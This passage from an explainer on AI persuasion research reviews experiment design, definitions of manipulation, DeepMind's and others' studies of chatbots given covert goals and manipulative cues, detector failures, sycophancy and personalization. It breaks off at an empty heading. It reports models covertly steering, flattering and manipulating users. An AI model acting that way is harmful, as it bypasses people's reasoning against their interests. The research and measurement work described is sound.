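# Separating personalization, empathy and persona from manipulation in tests of AI persuasion

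## How AI persuasion is measured, and what random assignment leaves unsolved

A large language model is a program that is trained on a great deal of text and can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. Since about 2022, researchers have been testing whether such conversations change what people think and do. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour caused by communication. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, a doctor who talks a hesitant patient into a vaccination has persuaded them. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

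Most tests of AI persuasion measure how far opinions move. A safety evaluation must also show whether the model's influence is dangerous, so the cause of the movement matters. A person's opinion may shift because the model deceived them, or because it was friendly, knew something about them, presented itself as an expert or supplied a lot of facts. The standard experiment measures the combined effect of these causes quite well.

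### A standard experiment

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to two or more conditions. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, because assignment is random, a difference in answers between the groups is an effect of the difference in conditions, plus some random noise.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, and their procedure is typical. Participants first rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, where one point is one percentage point. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. Participants could stop after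 two and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Both groups then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the mean final rating of the treatment group minus that of the control group.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the chatbot group ends at 61 while the control group ends at 52. The chatbot group moved 11 points, but the effect is 9 because the control group moved 2 points without talking to a persuasive chatbot. In the real data, the effect of a conversation with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 11.76 points.

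This subtraction does not require the first rating, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Researchers still use the first rating to adjust for chance differences between the groups and to handle dropouts. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. Such a difference could undo the balance that randomization created. The main results held when the researchers used each missing person's first rating in place of the second.

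A common worry is that participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their second rating to match. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experiments with over 12,000 people and told randomly chosen participants about the experimenter's intent. This did not change the treatment effects. The result is perhaps less reassuring for chatbot studies, because the purpose is more obvious when a program argues one side for nine minutes than when participants read a paragraph in a questionnaire.

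### What each control group subtracts

The effect is always a difference from something, and studies vary in what that something is.

In the simplest version, the control group has no conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an experiment on voters' leanings towards Biden or Trump, the control group answered five political questions instead of talking with the model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which about 24% of people who read no article agreed with its thesis, compared with 47% of those who read a human-written one. Subtracting the control group's result removes whatever would have happened without the message, such as drift in opinion or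 the effect of answering the same question twice. The measured effect still includes everything that comes with talking to a chatbot, including the novelty and the time spent on the topic.

An active control also removes the effect of simply talking with a model, because the comparison group has a conversation too, but about something unrelated to the outcome. The remaining difference is the effect of a persuasive conversation beyond that of an unrelated one. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had its control participants chat briefly with a model about travel. Six of its twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots interact, so merely using a chatbot could plausibly have shifted opinions by teaching people something about AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group used the same interface to discuss neutral subjects such as recycling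 or artificial sweeteners, while the treatment groups talked with a model that tried to get them to sign a petition.

To test whether conversation persuades more than static text, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o, with no chance to reply. Conversation with the same model beat the message by 2.94 points, or 41%, which puts the message's effect at roughly 7 points and the conversation's at roughly 10. The message alone therefore achieved most of the conversation's effect. The other 3 points may not come from dialogue itself, because seven turns also contain more words and more claims than one short message and take up more of the reader's time. Noels and colleagues cite experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Havin and colleagues in which dialogue did no better than static text.

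### Two chatbots

None of these control groups lets researchers determine why one persuasive chatbot moves people more than another. For example, researchers might instruct one chatbot to persuade users to support a higher minimum wage, and another to do the same with manipulative tactics. In the transcripts, the second chatbot opens with sympathy, writes twice as much, asks about the user's job and rent, and builds its case on the answers. Compared with an active control, the first chatbot moves people by 5 points and the second by 9.

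Random assignment has done its work here. The two groups of participants are alike, on average, in age, politics and stubbornness, so the extra 4 points really are an effect of meeting the second chatbot instead of the first. But random assignment balances people. It does nothing to balance the features of the two chatbots, because nobody assigned warmth separately from length, or length separately from the tactics. Write *m* for the contribution of the manipulative tactics, *w* for warmth, *l* for length and *p* for personal information, and suppose for the moment that contributions simply add up. The experiment then yields a single equation:

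*m* + *w* + *l* + *p* = 4

The tactics may account for all 4 points, or for none, with 1 point coming from warmth, 2 from length and 1 from personal information. They may even have put people off and reduced the effect by 2 points, while the other features added 6. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 4-point total, but it would not show how much each feature contributed.

A bundled treatment is a condition that changes several things at once, so that its effect cannot be credited to any one of them. Researchers can easily create one by accident, because a language model told to change one aspect of its writing rarely changes only that aspect. The survey reports that Pauli and colleagues found that instructions to be more or less persuasive also changed the length of the output. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it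 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In a study of donation chatbots by Yoon and colleagues, a bot representing UNICEF came out slightly more persuasive than one representing Save the Children, and the researchers suspected that the Save the Children bot's more forceful tone partly explained the difference.

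Whether bundling matters depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to release the second chatbot as it stands can use the 9 points directly, because users will encounter all its features together. But the comparison between chatbots doesn't show that manipulation adds 4 points. If length caused most of that difference, a developer who removed the tactics and kept the long answers would remove very little of the influence.

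Many experiments check whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. This is usually called a "manipulation check", where "manipulation" only means the change the experimenter made. The petition study compared eight persuasion strategies and tested whether each one raised the measures of its own intended mechanism above the average of the other seven. Such a check can confirm that the intended change occurred, but researchers need further measurements to find out what else the treatment changed.

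### Mediators and interactions

Warmth, length and personal details are properties of the messages, whereas trust is a response in the reader. Trust is the usual example of a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Among the studies in the survey, Chen and colleagues found that trust mediated the effect of a shopping chatbot's recommendation cues on users' intention to follow its advice, and Metzger and colleagues found that authoritative language raised trust and, through trust, acceptance.

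A mediator such as trust is harder to study than the treatment because researchers cannot randomly assign it. People who come to trust a chatbot may already be easier to persuade. Being persuaded may also increase trust. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which participants who had been open to the model's arguments came away more favourable towards AI, and those who had resisted came away less favourable. A questionnaire after the chat would show trust and persuasion rising together under either explanation.

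Factors can also interact, in which case their contributions don't simply add up as the equation above assumed. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose a plain chatbot moves people by 5 points, a warm one by 6, a personalized one by 6, and one that is both warm and personalized by 10. Warmth adds 1 point without personalization and 4 points with it, so the interaction is 4 − 1 = 3 points. The share due to warmth therefore has no single value. An experiment needs all four versions to detect this interaction, so comparing only the plain chatbot with the combined one would not reveal it.

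Hackenburg and colleagues tested all four combinations of two training methods (neither, each alone, and both). One method fine-tuned the model on conversations that had persuaded people before. The other had a second model pick the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. Picking replies added 2.32 points and fine-tuning added 0.26, but neither the fine-tuning effect nor the interaction was statistically significant. With other factors, the effect of one seems to depend more on another. According to the survey, Timm and colleagues found that personalization alone could do worse than a simple baseline, but became highly effective when the model used it to decide how to present statistics.

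### Information equivalence

Political scientists faced a version of this problem before it came up in research on chatbots. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments that vary one detail of a hypothetical scenario. For example, respondents read about a country that is building nuclear weapons, are told either that it is a democracy or that it isn't, and then say whether they would support attacking it. Respondents who read "democracy" also infer other things about the country. They may picture a rich European ally and be reluctant to attack it for that reason, rather than because it is a democracy.

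The formal statement needs four letters. *Z* is the version of the text that a respondent receives, *D* the belief that the researcher wants to change (that the country is a democracy), *B* the respondent's beliefs about the background, and *Y* the answer. Randomizing *Z* gives an unbiased estimate of the average of *Y*(*Z*=1) − *Y*(*Z*=0), the effect of the text. The researcher wants *Y*(*D*=1) − *Y*(*D*=0) with *B* held constant, the effect of the belief. To get from one to the other, *Z* must affect *Y* only through *D*. That has a consequence one can test, which Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence:

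*B*(*Z*=1) = *B*(*Z*=0) for every respondent

If this fails, the measured effect may be unrelated to the one the researcher wants to measure. They compare the problem to a medical trial, where the aim is to separate the effect of the active drug from the effect of swallowing a pill.

Such failures turned out to be common. Dafoe and colleagues put the nuclear scenario to 3,080 Americans and asked about ten background features of the country, such as its religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. In the basic version, all ten differed between the "democracy" and "not a democracy" groups. Adding details to the scenario helped mainly with those details and closely related ones. The main finding of the earlier research still held in the version with the best balance, where people were less willing to attack a democracy by a slightly larger margin. Bundling therefore makes a conclusion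 unreliable but not necessarily false. Dafoe and colleagues also reviewed the literature and found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of scenario-based experiments.

Chatbots make this problem worse because two chatbots differ throughout the conversation. In the nuclear scenario, the two texts differed by only one sentence, and readers inferred the other differences. Chatbot users draw inferences too, in addition to seeing different messages. Even if a researcher produced two sets of messages identical in everything except warmth, users might conclude that the warm chatbot was also more competent. Statistics cannot determine whether that inference should be removed or is part of how warmth persuades. The researcher has to decide beforehand which beliefs belong to the effect of interest and which count as background.

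### How often studies pull the parts apart

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between models and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no significant difference on average (a standardized effect of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Only one of the seven studies explicitly implemented personalization, and only in one of its two comparisons. The studies almost exclusively reported outcomes such as attitude change or compliance, without measuring the psychological processes behind them.

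The count of one somewhat understates the research in this field. Hölbling and colleagues searched only until May 2025 and included only direct comparisons with humans, which excludes experiments that vary personalization without a human persuader. Noels and colleagues, whose survey extends to October 2025, discuss about a dozen studies of personalization, though some of these also combine it with other features. For example, the survey lists a study by Costello and colleagues as a success of tailoring because conspiracy beliefs fell 21% after conversations with GPT-4. Those conversations were also interactive and full of counterarguments, so the 21% is not an estimate of what tailoring adds. On psychological processes, the survey covers trust, credibility and perceived empathy as indirect indicators of persuasion, but cites only a few studies that trace a path from such a perception to an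 outcome.

Pooling studies does not solve this problem, because studies also differ in several ways at once. In the seven that Hölbling and colleagues collected, every test of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single static message and every test of Claude used a live conversation. When the analysis considered only which AI model was used, the older GPT models looked slightly less persuasive than GPT-4, though not significantly so. Once it adjusted for format and subject area, they looked significantly more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with that many predictors and only twelve data points may be overfitted, and it would be rash to believe either ranking.

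## Why a change of mind does not show manipulation

In the minimum-wage example, the chatbot with manipulative tactics moved people 4 points further than the plain one. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, and the size of an opinion change reveals little about that, so the 4 points don't measure the amount of manipulation. People can change their minds a lot after a patient explanation with sound evidence, and may not change them at all after a clumsy guilt trip.

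### Manipulation and its relatives

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion among several. Google DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) build on this framework.

In their terms, rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the persuader is open about the goal. It succeeds only if the case withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, such as by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options.

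A chatbot that sells flood insurance persuades rationally if it shows the customer a flood map, the record of past claims and the price. It deceives if it invents a past flood. It can also manipulate without saying anything false, by dwelling on one ruined family until the customer is too frightened to look at the price. The insurer coerces the customer if it threatens to cancel their existing policy unless they buy the new one.

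The difficult part of the definition is the idea of circumventing reason, which Robert Noggle examines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Taken literally, the idea fits subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as people imagine them working. It doesn't fit guilt trips, nagging or exaggeration. The target of a guilt trip, for example, still deliberates. A definition this strict would exclude most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

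Noggle also discusses a looser version by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers misdirection, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment) and framing effects. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. But guilt trips and peer pressure are easy to notice and still seem manipulative. One reply is that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden.

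Noggle's own account also centres on the influencer. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes it as the view that an act is manipulative when an agent intentionally influences someone's attitudes in a certain way. This is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they intend anything. If a developer instructs a model to make users feel guilty, the developer's intention may be enough. If the model makes the same guilt appeal without any such instruction, there may be no intention behind it.

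In practice, Akbulut and colleagues count tactics in the transcripts, regardless of what produced them. They list eight "manipulative cues": appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, and casting doubt on the user's own perception. Users can see several of these tactics, so the list is broader in that respect than the idea of hidden influence.

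### Three borderline cases

Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage. It tells a shop owner that better pay reduces staff turnover, and tells a parent that it reduces child poverty. Assume both claims are true. Each listener gets a relevant fact and can examine it, so this looks like rational persuasion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even accurate information may manipulate through the choice of what to present. If the chatbot leaves out the rise in the shop's wage bill because the owner would care about it most, the argument survives the owner's scrutiny only because that fact is missing. Fitting an argument to the listener seems harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when it relies on the listener not noticing what was left out.

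A fear appeal aimed at a known anxiety is harder to judge. A user might mention that her father died of a stroke, and the chatbot might then bring up strokes when urging her to have her blood pressure checked. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative when it provokes excessive negative emotion by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. An accurate statement of her risk would not meet that definition. But if she already overestimates the risk, even an accurate statement could frighten her more than the facts warrant. Noggle's list of manipulative tactics includes focusing someone's attention on what they fear and heightening that fear. On that view, the appeal's aim matters as well as its accuracy. A rater would need to know the true risk and something about the user to judge the transcript.

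The third case is sympathy before advice. A chatbot writes "that sounds exhausting" to someone in debt and then explains, correctly, which debt to repay first. None of the eight cues covers this, though Noggle's tactics do include charming someone into wanting to please you. The sympathy supports a distressed user's reasoning if it only helps them take in the explanation. It undermines that reasoning if a lender's chatbot uses it to keep the user from comparing interest rates, even if every figure is right. Both conversations could contain the same words and lead to the same change in the user's opinion.

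A chatbot's sympathy may also lead a user to believe that the chatbot cares about them. If that belief is false and someone designed the chatbot to produce it, the sympathy is deceptive, although the advice isn't.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. On their definition, manipulation always involves this harm, though other considerations may outweigh it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or behaviour and the change is against the person's interests.

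Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A chatbot that uses invented statistics to get a smoker to quit does process harm but probably improves the outcome. Someone who loses money on honest but mistaken financial advice suffers a bad outcome without being manipulated. A guilt appeal that the user laughs off does only process harm, and an opinion scale won't register it.

European rules focus mainly on outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation primarily by its outcomes. A study that measures only how far opinions moved does not show that the AI used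 such a technique, or that significant harm resulted or was likely.

Experimenters can't test directly for the legal threshold of significant harm, because causing participants such harm would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure changes in belief and small real decisions as a proxy for outcome harm. They give two reasons for also measuring the process. Developers can observe a model's behaviour before release, when no real outcomes have occurred yet. And if manipulative behaviour reliably predicted success, counting it would provide an easy warning signal.

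### From a larger effect to a verdict

The inference from a persuasion score to a charge of manipulation has three premises:

1. The model moved people more than the comparison did.
2. The extra movement came from the model's tactics.
3. Those tactics were manipulative.

The claim that the model changed people's minds more is informative only if the comparison was a good one. A chatbot can seem persuasive because the control material was dull.

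Even with a good comparison, the tactics may have contributed nothing, as in the minimum-wage example. Transcripts can show that a chatbot used guilt appeals, but users may have changed their minds because of facts it also presented, or despite the guilt appeals.

A tactic that changes someone's mind may not be manipulative. A vivid example can correct a person's neglect of a real danger or exaggerate a small one. Whether the tactic is manipulative depends on how it affected the person's reasoning, which an opinion scale doesn't measure.

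A study that finds no extra change in people's views also does not show that the model is free of manipulation, because failed attempts to manipulate still do process harm, which is harm from the manipulative method itself, whatever its result.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues tested the link between manipulative behaviour and its effects in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

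Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others, in two groups, chatted with the model for at least five turns while it pursued a covert goal of winning them over to one side. The groups differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. Under explicit steering, the prompt instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it gave the model a covert goal without mentioning the cues, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

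The policy questions included whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two dietary supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could ask for a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial. The funds, the supplements and the organizations seeking donations were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

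Akbulut and colleagues sorted belief changes into two kinds. A belief was "strengthened" if a participant who started neutral or leaning towards the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, such as from 40 to 20. A belief was "flipped" if a participant who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of eligible participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

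| Outcome | Cards | Chat, non-explicit steering | Chat, explicit steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
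| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chats did best against the cards in finance, where explicit steering multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76, compared with 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. In policy, both kinds of chat significantly beat the cards on both belief measures and on petitions, but not on donations. In health, the only significant gain over the cards was in flipped beliefs under explicit steering. The non-explicit chat strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the cards did.

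These comparisons with the cards don't isolate manipulation, or even persuasion by a machine, because a chat, unlike a card, is also interactive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the finance chats worked well because conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If so, ordinary learning could explain part of the finance effect, the largest in the evaluation. The cards also varied between domains. The health cards, presented as focus group reviews, strengthened 58% of beliefs, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The health chats therefore had much less room to outperform their cards.

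Comparing the two chat groups removes most of these problems, since both groups talked with the same model. The comparison also involves two quantities that Akbulut and colleagues distinguish. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured here as the share of its responses that contain at least one of the eight cues. Efficacy is how much its conversations change people.

To measure propensity, a second language model labelled every response in the policy chats. It found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The instruction to manipulate had clearly worked, though the model also produced some cues without it. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. The figures for flipped beliefs were 49% and 46%, and the samples can't rule out a gap of several points. Nothing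 in the table suggests that efficacy rose in proportion to propensity.

The cue counts are approximate. The labelling model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but only 57.3% of the time on difficult ones. Human experts and laypeople also disagreed about the difficult cases. One would expect both results if many real messages resemble the borderline cases above.

Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. The gap in flipped health beliefs, 55% against 41%, is the best evidence in the evaluation that instructions to manipulate can make a chatbot more effective. But the instructions also changed more than the chatbot's tactics. On a five-point scale, health participants rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.32 against 2.78) and more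 helpful (3.16 against 2.71). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made its conversations less engaging, and the explicit prompt may have partly overcome this. They counted cues only in the policy chats, so the number in the health chats is unknown.

The association with belief change also differed between individual cues. In the policy chats, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change towards the model's side, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the user's sources were associated with more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. A model might appeal to fear mainly when a user is already resisting, which would make the appeals look counterproductive even if they helped a little.

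Outcomes also varied by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or commit money in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. In policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. Because these tests pooled the conditions within each country, they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, but not how much more the chatbot influenced people than the cards did in each country. A country where people donate readily would differ from the others even if the chatbot had no effect there.

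### The same tactics with good and bad aims

The DeepMind studies varied the instruction to manipulate. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also varied what the manipulation was for. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday subjects such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and it either used the participant's profile or didn't, which made six conditions. When it had a hidden incentive of either kind, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. A lonely user, for example, might meet a chatbot that tried to make them dependent on it, or one with the hidden aim of supporting their wellbeing.

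The versions drew on the same set of tactics, so this design separates process from outcome. The odds of a shift towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden incentive was harmful. But the prosocial versions also used manipulation, so by Akbulut and colleagues' definition they did process harm even when the user ended up better off. A safety test that looked only for harmful belief changes would pass these prosocial versions.

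Shen and colleagues then asked whether existing tools for spotting manipulation could predict how much people's beliefs changed. They applied four automated frameworks, which yielded nine scores, to all the conversations. Eight scores, including those for deception and manipulative tactics, had practically no correlation with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.137.

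This result fits the DeepMind finding, but two problems with how change was measured would hide any real link between tactics and success. Shen and colleagues correlated the scores with the absolute size of the change, so a participant who moved 15 points away from the chatbot's aim counted the same as one who moved 15 points towards it. People also rarely put a slider back in exactly the same place. As Shen and colleagues point out, the detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is a different task from predicting belief change.

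### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In all of the DeepMind chats and most of Shen and colleagues' conditions, somebody had given the model an agenda, but opinions can also change without one. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. One group's chatbot had instructions to maintain, as far as was tenable, that feminism has not gone far enough. Another's had the same instructions for the view that it has gone too far, and a third's had no assigned stance. None of the chatbots had instructions to persuade. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

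Participants rated how far feminism has gone, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), before and after the chatbot conversations. Relative to the control group, the "not far enough" chatbot moved people 0.96 points towards its side, and the "too far" chatbot moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The chatbot without a stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 0–100 scale, the first shift would be almost 10 points and the other two about 4 points each.

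Frantzi and colleagues attribute the drift in the third group to a leaning that the model acquired in training. Whether this would be manipulation depends on the philosophical definition. If manipulation requires intention, it probably isn't, since nobody meant to change the participants' views. On the hidden-influence account it might be, because a user who thinks the model is neutral can't easily notice its leaning. The drift may also have a more innocent explanation, such as good arguments being easier to find on one side of this topic, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge, or participants feeling social pressure to give a progressive answer.

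The transcripts give further reason not to treat a large effect as a sign of manipulation. The most persuasive chatbot, "not far enough", introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and engaged with the stated reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed with it. The "too far" chatbot engaged with the reasons of only 25% of the users who disagreed with it, and it hedged and changed the subject much more often. So in this study, the chatbot with the larger effect also appeared to rely more on rational persuasion.

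Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They coded it as a pattern of reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge, and found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group. Users who encountered it felt that the chatbot was more persuasive and closer to their own views, but their opinions didn't change measurably more (a difference of −0.05 on the 11-point scale, with a standard error of 0.25). Because so few conversations were free of sycophancy, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the drift in the third group. The study also didn't assign sycophancy at random. Still, the finding suggests that users' impressions of how persuasive a chatbot was are a poor measure of whether it persuaded them.

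### Deliberation as a standard

If the size of a shift in opinion can't separate good influence from bad, its direction might help. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx used deliberative polls as their standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies. They then study balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts from competing sides and give their views again. People who disagree about policy may still accept this as a fair way for people to change their minds.

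The three researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and chatbots. They then ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were instructed to be discussion partners, not advocates. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after a chat as it had in the polls. This association was significant for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but absent among participants who had only chatted about travel.

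This is mildly reassuring about those six models, though it concerns where people ended up more than how they got there. A chatbot that used guilt and invented statistics to push people in the direction of the polls would score as well as one that explained the issues. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts in opinion can be produced in different ways, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target. They also note that a model could depart from the polls for a good reason, such as supplying information that the citizens never saw.

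The two processes did differ in how they changed the spread of opinions on the general political questions. The standard deviation, on a 0–10 scale, fell by 0.13 after the polls and rose by 0.11 after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear would push people on opposite sides further apart. They did not test this explanation, and the increase after the chats was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

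## Personalization: what is tailored, and how much it persuades

Personalization means changing a model's output based on information about the individual user. A chatbot needs such information to tell users what they want to hear, but the same information lets it choose the facts that matter to them and skip the ones they already know.

People worried about personalized persuasion before chatbots existed. Hackenburg and colleagues recall the publicity around claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, "microtargeted" individual voters in the UK's EU referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Language models make such targeting easier because they can write a different message for every recipient. Experimental results differ on how much personalization adds to persuasion. Some experiments found no effect, one found 81.7% higher odds of agreement, and the largest found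 a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Much of the difference comes from what each study compared its personalized messages with.

### Five kinds of tailoring

Health researchers worked out the main distinctions for leaflets and websites adapted to each reader, before language models came into use. Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues define tailoring as any method of making a message individual to its receiver. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and personalized chatbots, sets out their scheme of five techniques. Suppose a health service wants its chatbot to persuade Maria, a 58-year-old bus driver, to take a home test for bowel cancer.

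| Technique | What it does | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Puts the message in a setting that means something to the user | "You can do the test at home before an early shift." |
| Identification | Uses the person's name or picture | "Maria, your test kit is ready." |
| Claim of customization | Tells the user that the message was made for them | "I put this together especially for you." |
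| Feedback | Gives users information about themselves | "Your answers suggest that you doubt the test works." |
| Content matching | Addresses the user's own position on whatever drives the behaviour | Evidence that the test catches cancers early |

Content matching changes the argument itself, whereas contextualization changes only its setting. If Maria had no doubts about the test but was disgusted by the idea of handling a stool sample, the evidence in the last row would not address her objection. A message matched to her would instead explain how the kit avoids contact with the sample.

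A single message can combine several techniques. *Decision Support and the Effectiveness of Web-based Delivery and Information Tailoring* describes a study of real bowel cancer screening that combined feedback with content matching. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether screening works, whether they could manage the test and how much it repelled them. The system chose its reply to each rating, reinforcing answers that favoured screening and trying to motivate people whose answers did not.

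The labels vary between studies, which makes results hard to compare. Hawkins and colleagues reserve "personalization" for the first three rows of the table. *Combining Users' Needs With Health Behavior Models*, on a programme for heart patients, uses the word for mentions of details such as the reader's first name, age or hometown, and calls changes to the content "adaptation". *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers* counts an app's output as feedback if it acknowledges the user's situation, so the reply "caring for your grandmother at night sounds hard" would qualify, though another researcher might code it as empathy. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* notes that many publications use "tailoring" and "personalisation" interchangeably.

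### How tailoring can persuade without manipulating

*The Kanker Nazorg Wijzer (Cancer Aftercare Guide) protocol*, which describes a website for cancer survivors, gives the standard account of why tailoring works. Readers get less redundant information, pay more attention to what remains and think about it more carefully, none of which bypasses their reasoning. The elaboration likelihood model, a widely used psychological theory of persuasion, similarly predicts that people examine an argument more closely when the subject matters to them personally, and otherwise rely more on surface cues such as who is speaking. On this account, tailoring helps a good argument persuade, but it also makes readers more likely to notice when an argument is bad.

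Content matching has the best claim to being rational persuasion. A doctor who asks why a patient is refusing a vaccine and then addresses that reason is doing what a good adviser should. But the worry from the previous section still applies, because a persuader who learns what matters most to someone can use that knowledge to decide what to leave out.

Using a reader's name or saying that a message was customized for them adds no information about the question at hand. At best it gets them to read the rest, but it may also persuade them by making them feel that the writer is on their side. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) note in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* that messages fitted to a reader's religion or politics may raise trust by suggesting a shared group. Such trust would help a weak argument as much as a strong one.

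The effect of tailoring is harder to measure even when it works in harmless ways. The heart-patient study cites an online programme for quitting smoking, in which perceived relevance and how much people read both mediated the effect of tailoring. If tailoring gets people to read more, part of its effect comes from the extra reading, and a longer generic text might have worked as well if people had finished it.

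### Being tailored and seeming tailored

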